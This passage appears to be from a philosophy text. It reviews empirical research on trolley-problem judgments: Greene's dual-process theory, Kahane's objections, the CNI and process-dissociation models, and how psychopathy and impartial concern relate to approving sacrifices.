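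This objection does not count against the psychological theory. Greene can also reply that he wants people to rely less on gut responses only when a problem is unfamiliar, whereas the patients have lost the responses that guide everyday life. But he can't cite the patients as examples of improved moral judgment.

### Content and intuitiveness

Kahane's main objection is that the studies don't separate whether a judgment is consequentialist or deontological from whether it is intuitive. Greene's team compared approval of pushing the stranger, a consequentialist answer that most people find counterintuitive, with refusal, a deontological answer that most people find intuitive. Either factor might explain any difference between the two. To find out which one does, researchers also need cases in which the consequentialist answer is the intuitive one. In a famous example from Kant, who held that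 one must not lie even to prevent a murder, most people find it obvious that one should lie.

| | Intuitive | Counterintuitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialist answer** | Lie to prevent harm | Push the stranger |
| **Deontological answer** | Refuse to push | Refuse to lie |

Kahane and colleagues ran an imaging experiment with both kinds of case. They first asked 18 people without philosophical training for their unreflective judgments, and called an answer intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. A separate group then judged the dilemmas in a scanner. The differences in brain activity depended almost entirely on whether an answer was intuitive. People who approved of pushing the stranger showed very similar patterns to people who refused to lie, although the first answer is consequentialist and the second deontological.

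This is strong evidence against a general link between consequentialist judgment and a distinct kind of processing, but weaker evidence for Kahane's own view that counterintuitive judgments of either kind involve controlled processing. People rated the counterintuitive judgments as more difficult, but did not take longer over them or show more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Kahane's team also did not find these effects in the comparison closest to Greene's 2004 study. They found more activity in a part of the anterior cingulate cortex that other researchers have linked to emotional conflict and guilt.

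Greene told Kahane that he had meant the more general claim about intuitive and counterintuitive judgments. Kahane replies that this claim is nearly a truism and does not support consequentialism. If overriding any intuition takes effort, the effort does not show that the resulting judgment is better.

Kahane also suggests that people who approve of pushing weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to harm, and decide that the first is stronger in this case. He argues that their effort can't be going into the sum, since everyone knows that five is more than one. Weighing duties in this way would be deontological, because act utilitarianism recognises only one duty, to bring about the best outcome. In support, he notes that most people who approve call the push permissible, whereas act utilitarianism would require it, and that approval often goes with guilt. The guilt is weak evidence,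 since someone who had simply counted lives might also feel terrible afterwards. The distinction between permitted and required is harder to reconcile with Greene's view that these people reason in a utilitarian way.

Deliberation may not usually lead people to approve of a sacrifice, even if everyone who approves has deliberated. For example, if 60 of 100 people refuse at once and the other 40 deliberate, after which 15 approve and 25 refuse, then every approval comes from deliberation, but most people who deliberate refuse. Greene has some evidence that deliberation favours approval. In one experiment, people approved of more sacrifices after working on puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. However, Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, points out that this experiment used dilemmas in which the victim would die anyway, and many deontologists would approve of the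 sacrifice in such cases.

### The CNI model

A "yes" to a sacrifice can have several causes. The person may care a great deal about saving the five, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. Dale and Gawronski imagine someone who would pull the lever in the switch case even if it saved only one person. This person's "yes" has nothing to do with the greater good, but the usual method counts it as utilitarian.

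In 2017 Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model to separate these causes. They used four kinds of dilemma, in which a moral norm either forbids or requires an action, and the action's benefits are either greater or smaller than its costs. From the answers, the model estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and general preference for inaction (*I*). For a forbidden action whose benefits exceed its costs, as in the footbridge case, the probability that someone chooses to act is

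p(action) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With probability *C*, the person decides based on consequences and acts. If not, the person follows the norm with probability *N* and refrains. If neither consequences nor the norm determines the response, the person refrains with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*.

Suppose *C* is 0.3, *N* is 0.2 and *I* is 0.5. The probability of acting is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 58 percent. If *I* rises to 0.7, the probability falls to about 47 percent, although the person cares about consequences as much as before. In an ordinary trolley study, this would look like a decline in utilitarian judgment.

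In the other dilemmas, the forbidden action does more harm than good, so consequences also count against it and the first *C* drops out of the equation. The probability of acting becomes 28 percent when *I* is 0.5 and about 17 percent when *I* is 0.7. In both conditions, people are 30 percentage points more likely to take the beneficial action than the harmful one. This gap equals *C*, so *C* has not changed between the conditions.

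Greene's theory suggests that distraction should lower *C*, because it interferes with reasoning about costs and benefits. In two of the 2017 studies, distraction made people less willing to act in dilemmas like the footbridge case, but it did so by raising *I*, while *C* stayed about the same. The theory also suggests that greater personal involvement should arouse emotion and so raise *N*. In two further studies, greater involvement raised *I* but lowered *N*.

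A defender of Greene could say that inaction is a deontological response, since "first, do no harm" is a moral rule. On this reading, personal involvement strengthens an emotional aversion to acting, as Greene would expect, and distraction makes the aversion harder to suppress. Dale and Gawronski answer that following moral norms is surely deontological too, so the defender would still have to explain why involvement lowered *N*. They also cite a 2018 study in which happiness lowered *N* but left *I* unchanged. If happiness works by weakening the emotional aversion to harm, the defender has to claim that emotion affects *I* in one experiment and *N* in the other. Greene could posit several emotional processes, but he would then have to give up the simple opposition between one emotional process and one reasoning process.

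Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the CNI model assumes people never make mistakes in applying their concerns. Someone who cares about consequences but misjudges which choice is better shows up in the model as insensitive to consequences. The finding that distraction does not change *C* therefore depends partly on an untested assumption. But Quinlan and Cohen make the same criticism of studies that classify every "yes" as utilitarian and every "no" as deontological, so it doesn't support Greene's interpretation of the load results either.

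### Greene's revised theory

The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued that both answers to a sacrificial dilemma can be intuitive. He and Bence Bago asked people to answer quickly while holding something in memory, and then to answer again after as much thought as they liked. Most of those who approved of the sacrifice in their final answer had also approved in their first, so they had not needed deliberation to correct an initial refusal.

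In 2023 Greene accepted De Neys's case that neither response is reliably faster. He agreed that both come to mind quickly and that people then need further thought to choose between them. But he still claimed that two distinct systems produce them, relying mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage. Patients with ventromedial damage approve of more sacrifices. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and imagination, approve of fewer. Those patients also had stronger skin responses, a sign of emotional arousal. Greene cites a similar shift toward refusal after damage to part of the amygdala.

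These contrasts resemble what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Bammel (2024) explains in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* that researchers look for one injury that impairs one ability but not another, and a second injury that does the reverse. They then infer that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The moral studies don't meet this standard, because a single yes-or-no answer does not measure two abilities separately. More approvals after an injury could mean less concern for norms or less reluctance to act, and the CNI model was designed to distinguish these possibilities. The lesion studies do show that different injuries can shift people's answers in opposite directions, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on how long people deliberate.

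Greene now describes the two systems with a distinction that the psychologist Fiery Cushman borrowed from research on learning. A *model-based* system represents the outcomes each action would lead to and attaches value to them. A *model-free* system attaches value directly to types of action, based on how they have turned out in the past. Greene attributes approval of the sacrifice to the model-based system and refusal to the model-free one. He grants that comparing five deaths with one may take little deliberation, but still calls the comparison recognisably rational.

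This change affects the indirect route, which advises people to trust conscious reasoning over gut responses on unfamiliar problems. If people can also approve of the push quickly and without much deliberation, that advice no longer specifically favors approval. Greene could instead advise people to trust model-based judgments on such problems, since past experience may be a poor guide to new kinds of action. This reply has some merit, because a person who can work out what a new action would cause has an advantage over one who relies on habit. But Königs's objection still applies, because knowing what the push would cause does not settle whether only the outcome matters.

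## Personality and attitude surveys: who approves of the sacrifice, and why

If Greene is right, many people who approve of pushing the stranger do so out of concern for the greater good, not just because they mind killing less than others. Psychologists have tested this by comparing people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas with their personalities and other moral views.

### Do the dilemmas oppose the two theories?

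We can't infer concern for the greater good from a "yes" if the dilemma doesn't offer a greater good to choose. For *Methodological Issues in the Scientific Study of Moral Judgement*, Kahane and the philosopher Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to sort Greene's dilemmas by the considerations that could plausibly support each answer. The five found the intended conflict between consequences and duty in only 48 percent of the personal dilemmas and 45 percent of the impersonal ones. Some of the others set self-interest against duty, such as the one in which the architect considers killing an unpleasant boss.

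Researchers had used the same dilemmas to study patients with prefrontal damage, so Kahane and Shackel, in *Do Abnormal Responses Show Utilitarian Bias?*, argued that it was too early to call those patients unusually utilitarian. *Koenigs et al. reply* (2008) repeated the original analysis using the philosophers' classification and got the same result, so badly chosen dilemmas don't explain the patients' answers.

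Answers also depend on how the question is worded. "Is it appropriate?" could mean either that the act is permitted or that it is required, and "Would you do it?" calls for a prediction of one's own behavior. In a 2006 study that Kahane and Shackel cite, 69 percent of people judged acts like the push wrong, which suggests that 31 percent thought them permissible, but only 8 percent said they would do them.

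Even a well-worded question about a well-chosen dilemma tests very little of utilitarianism. A person who would push the stranger to save five might refuse to do it to save two, or might think that lying is always wrong. Kahane and Shackel knew of no subject in any experiment who chose the best overall outcome every time. To find out whether people who approve of sacrifices share a utilitarian outlook, researchers have to ask them about more than sacrifices.

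### Psychopathy and two routes to the same answer

In *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), Bartels and Pizarro gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases, and asked whether they would make the sacrifice. The students also filled in three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathy, marked by low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking, with items such as "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people. The third measured how meaningless life seemed to them. Bartels and Pizarro reasoned that killing one to save five might look like a simple math problem to someone who sees no meaning in life.

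For each trait, students who scored higher were more willing to make the sacrifice. A correlation of 0 would mean no such tendency, and 1 would mean a perfect match.

| Trait | Correlation, all 14 dilemmas | Controlling for gender and social desirability | Correlation, seven approved dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | .38 | .34 | .30 |
| Machiavellianism | .35 | .34 | .19 |
| Life seems meaningless | .21 | .16 | .21 |

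The middle column gives standardised regression coefficients, which measure how strongly each trait predicts the answers after controlling for gender and for a tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The last column uses only the seven dilemmas in which Kahane and Shackel's philosophers found a real conflict between utilitarianism and deontology. When Bartels and Pizarro entered all three traits together, psychopathy and Machiavellianism still predicted approval, but a sense of meaninglessness did not.

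These correlations are moderate. Differences in psychopathy account for about 14 percent of the variation in the students' willingness to sacrifice. Bartels and Pizarro add that "only the minority of participants who scored high" on each trait preferred the sacrifice overall. They also stress that their questionnaire can't show that any of the students had clinical psychopathy.

Self-interest may explain part of the result. In nine of the 14 dilemmas, the sacrifice also saves the person making the decision, who might be on an overloaded life raft or hiding from soldiers. The correlation with psychopathy averages about .27 across these nine dilemmas and .15 across the other five. For Machiavellianism the averages are .27 and .09, and the correlation in the footbridge case is only .06. Three of the seven dilemmas that the philosophers approved also save the decider, so the re-test doesn't rule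 out self-interest. But the dilemmas also differ in other ways. *Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) describes earlier work by Rosas and Koenigs, who noted that some of the victims would die anyway.

Bartels and Pizarro conclude that people can approve of the sacrifice for two different reasons. Some reason their way to it, and earlier studies had found more approval among people with better working memory and a more deliberative style of thinking. Others approve because they are less averse to causing a death. Patil and colleagues (2021) point out that Greene's theory allows for both, since it treats deliberation and aversion to harm as independent. The theory predicts that people with a weaker emotional response to causing harm will approve more often, so the correlation with psychopathy doesn't refute it. But the correlation does mean that we can't infer from someone's approval that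 they reasoned about the greater good.

Most studies of offenders and psychiatric patients had not found this link. Bartels and Pizarro cite three, published in 2009 and 2010, that found no reliable association between psychopathy and answers to moral dilemmas. They suggest, but did not test, that people with a diagnosis may try to seem average because they fear their answers could affect their treatment or imprisonment. Koenigs and colleagues did report more approval of the sacrifice among psychopaths in 2012, but Kahane warns that the dilemmas in such studies often let the decider save his own life.

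### Does approval go with impartial concern?

Only some of the people who approve of the sacrifice might have antisocial traits, and the rest might be moved by impartial concern. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of such concern in four online studies of Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. Each study used dilemmas in which the agent would have to harm someone up close, including the footbridge case.

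| Study | People | What the team compared with approval | Correlation | After controlling for psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Lenience about wrongdoing in business | .25 | Not reliable |
| 2 | 283 | Belief that only self-interested acts are rational | .16 | Not reliable |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −.10 (not reliable) | Not reliable |
| 2 | 283 | Giving from an imagined $100 bonus | −.12 | Not reliable |
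| 3 | 190 | Utilitarian views on aid and future generations | About 0 | About 0 |
| 4 | 232 | Choosing the greater good over self, family or country | About 0 | Not reliable |

In the first study, people who approved of sacrifices were more tolerant of acts such as an executive padding an expense account. After the team controlled for psychopathy, the yes-or-no answers no longer predicted this tolerance, but ratings of how wrong the sacrifice was still predicted it weakly (a correlation of .16). A utilitarian might also care less than other people about conventional rules, so the team turned to attitudes more distinctive of utilitarianism.

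The second study measured how close people felt to humanity as a whole and how much of the bonus they would give to a charity working in the developing world. Approvers gave slightly less. They were also slightly more likely to agree that an act is irrational unless it serves one's own interest, though not that such an act is morally wrong. Controlling for psychopathy removed these links but revealed no link between approval and generosity. The lack of a link with generosity matters more for Greene, because one should have emerged if antisocial people had been masking the generosity of impartial reasoners among the approvers.

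The third study asked about practical questions on which utilitarians have distinctive views, such as whether well-off people must help the poor abroad. The fourth used scenarios that stated which choice would do more good, such as one in which a man could save either his mother or an important peace negotiator. Approval of sacrifices did not predict the answers in either study. In the fourth, it correlated with somewhat greater impartiality toward family and country (.16), but this too was no longer reliable once the team controlled for psychopathy. People with more psychopathic traits put less weight on family and country and were also less willing to make sacrifices of their own for strangers.

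The samples were large enough to rule out a strong link between approval and impartial concern, but not a weak one. The fourth study also let people give away part of a real bonus of up to a dollar. This test was uninformative because 41 percent of people gave nothing, and donations were unrelated to psychopathy and to the answers about the greater good, as well as to approval.

Kahane and colleagues also claim that approval among people with psychopathic traits depends heavily on self-interest, but their evidence is mixed. In the second study, people high in psychopathy were more likely to say they would *perform* the sacrifice when it would save them too, while people low in psychopathy showed no such difference. But the two groups did not reliably differ in how much self-interest affected their judgments of whether the sacrifice was right. Bartels and Pizarro asked people what they would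 do, so some of the correlation they found may also reflect a readiness to act rather than a moral view.

Earlier experiments that Kahane and colleagues cite provide better evidence against impartiality. People's willingness to sacrifice someone depended on whether those who would die or be saved were compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, black or white. A utilitarian would give all of them equal weight. Kahane thinks most people who approve of the sacrifice are following the ordinary idea that it is better, other things being equal, to save more lives. Someone can believe this without believing that everyone matters equally or that one must always do the most good possible.

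### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways in which utilitarianism departs from common morality. Utilitarianism permits *instrumental harm*, harming some people as a means of benefiting more, and it demands *impartial beneficence*, equal concern for everyone's well-being, however much one must give up. The paper illustrates both with an incident from 2017, when Peter Singer was due to speak by video link to an effective altruism club at a Canadian university. Singer's writings had inspired the club, which encouraged people to give money where it would do the most good, but activists prevented him from speaking because he defends killing some severely disabled infants.

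The team developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two separately. Asking people whether they accept utilitarianism would not have worked well, because many like the principle in the abstract but reject its implications in particular cases.

Among ordinary people, those who accepted instrumental harm were no more likely than anyone else to favour impartial beneficence. People who had more empathic concern, identified more with humanity or cared more about future generations scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with stronger psychopathic traits were more accepting of instrumental harm, while more religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence.

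The difference may extend to people's brains. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, people who have given a kidney to a stranger tend to have a large right amygdala and to be good at recognising fearful faces, whereas studies of psychopathy have found the opposite pattern. Giving a kidney to a stranger is an extreme case of impartial beneficence, so the comparison suggests that caring for strangers and tolerating harm may depend on opposing dispositions. But both groups are unusual, so the comparison does not show what happens in ordinary people's brains when they consider a trolley problem.

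In a sample of moral philosophers, by contrast, the two attitudes were closely associated. Utilitarianism implies both, so philosophers who accept it may have adopted both because of the theory. Everett and Kahane (2020), in *Switching Tracks?*, therefore argue that sacrificial dilemmas capture only one of the ways utilitarianism conflicts with common sense. This limits how far Greene can extend his results. He wants to apply them to global poverty, but a study of why people approve of pushing a stranger won't explain why some of them think they should help strangers abroad.

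### Process dissociation and moral concern

Greene and three colleagues replied in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018). They say they have always called a judgment utilitarian because it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. This settles the dispute over the word but doesn't explain why people approve of the sacrifice. To investigate why, they used process dissociation, a method Conway and Gawronski (2013) applied in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*.

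The method uses two versions of each dilemma. In one, harming someone produces the better outcome, and in the other it doesn't. From how often a person refuses to do harm in each version, researchers calculate two scores:

- *U*, the utilitarian score, is the refusal rate when harm does not produce the better outcome, minus the refusal rate when it does.
- *D*, the deontological score, is the refusal rate when harm does produce the better outcome, divided by 1 − *U*.

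Suppose Anna and Ben each refuse half of the beneficial sacrifices, but Anna refuses 90 percent of the sacrifices that aren't worth making and Ben refuses 60 percent. Anna's *U* is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and her *D* is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Ben's scores are 0.1 and about 0.56. Anna cares more than Ben both about outcomes and about not doing harm, but an ordinary study would treat them as identical because these differences cancel out.

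Conway's team replicated many of Kahane's findings when they scored the answers in the ordinary way. When they used process dissociation, however, antisocial traits were associated with a lower *D* but not a higher *U*. In an essay for the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online exchange with Kahane, Conway reports that these traits are also associated with a somewhat lower *U*, and that the same pattern appeared in a 2021 study using the CNI model. Like Ben, people high in psychopathy approve of more sacrifices because they are less reluctant to do harm, and they pay less attention than others to whether the harm does any good.

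People who care strongly about being moral score high on both measures, as Anna does. This is good evidence that many ordinary people who approve of a sacrifice are trying to minimise harm, and that Bartels and Pizarro's result doesn't describe everyone who approves. It supports Greene against the suggestion that approval mostly reflects callousness.

The finding doesn't show that people with high *U* scores are impartial in the utilitarian sense. *U* measures whether someone responds to outcomes in the dilemmas, and a person can do that while giving nothing to distant strangers and always putting family first. As Conway and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is it fair to kill one to save five?*, the scores describe patterns of response rather than philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms. So a high *U* is not direct evidence of controlled reasoning either. Kahane can accept the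 finding, since he already thinks most people see some moral value in saving more lives.

The 2018 paper also examined the answers of 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. Those who called themselves consequentialists endorsed sacrifices more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did, which confirms that the dilemmas can distinguish consequentialists from deontologists. But Conway calls it a "non sequitur" to infer that ordinary people who give the same answers hold the same theory. Philosophers are also a poor guide to other people because their attitudes to harm and to beneficence are correlated, unlike those of other people.

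### Dilemmas of self-sacrifice

If people approve of sacrifices because they reason impartially, that reasoning should also make them more willing to sacrifice themselves. Simpson (2024) tested this in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, a doctoral thesis that extends process dissociation to self-sacrifice. The method gave each person separate utilitarian scores for sacrificing others and for sacrificing oneself. It also separated utilitarian self-sacrifice from altruism.

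People who did better on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, had higher utilitarian scores in both kinds of dilemma. Telling people to rely on reason also raised both scores. People with higher scores on either measure contributed more in a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pool. Across the first four studies, with 1,418 participants in total, Simpson found a group who scored higher than others on both utilitarian measures and on the puzzles.

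These results are the best survey evidence for Greene's view, because they link reflection to a willingness to make sacrifices as well as to impose them on others. They also suggest why Kahane's studies, which did not separate a response to outcomes from reluctance to do harm, found no such link. But participants told to rely on reason may infer which answer the experimenter considers reasonable. And a public goods game tests whether people will contribute to a group they belong to, which is a much weaker test of impartiality than giving to strangers who can offer nothing in return.

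### From a person's character to a theory's truth

Bartels and Pizarro argue that the research on psychopathy doesn't show that utilitarianism is wrong, because the character of people who accept a theory can't settle whether the theory is correct. A person can also give a utilitarian answer without accepting the theory. Bartels and Pizarro imagine a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge whether or not it saves anyone. He would give the utilitarian answer in the footbridge case, but his answer wouldn't be evidence for or against utilitarianism.

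Bartels and Pizarro criticize psychologists who treat refusing the sacrifice as a mistake and approving it as a sign of good moral judgment. By that standard, some of the best moral judges would be callous and manipulative people. Bartels and Pizarro grant that emotional detachment might help someone do the right thing in a rare emergency, but they doubt that it makes for good judgment in everyday life.

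Kahane and colleagues argue that if approval of sacrifices has little to do with real utilitarianism, then its link with psychopathy doesn't count against the theory, but its link with deliberation doesn't count in the theory's favour either. Greene can't dismiss the first link as irrelevant and still rely on the second.

A deontologist who turned Greene's debunking argument around would face a similar limit. She could argue that some people approve of the push only because they feel too little aversion to killing, so their approval deserves less trust, but she would be assuming that the aversion helps people notice something morally important. Berker raised the same possibility when he suggested that consequentialist judgments may overlook the separateness of persons, and we cannot use a personality questionnaire to determine whether they do.
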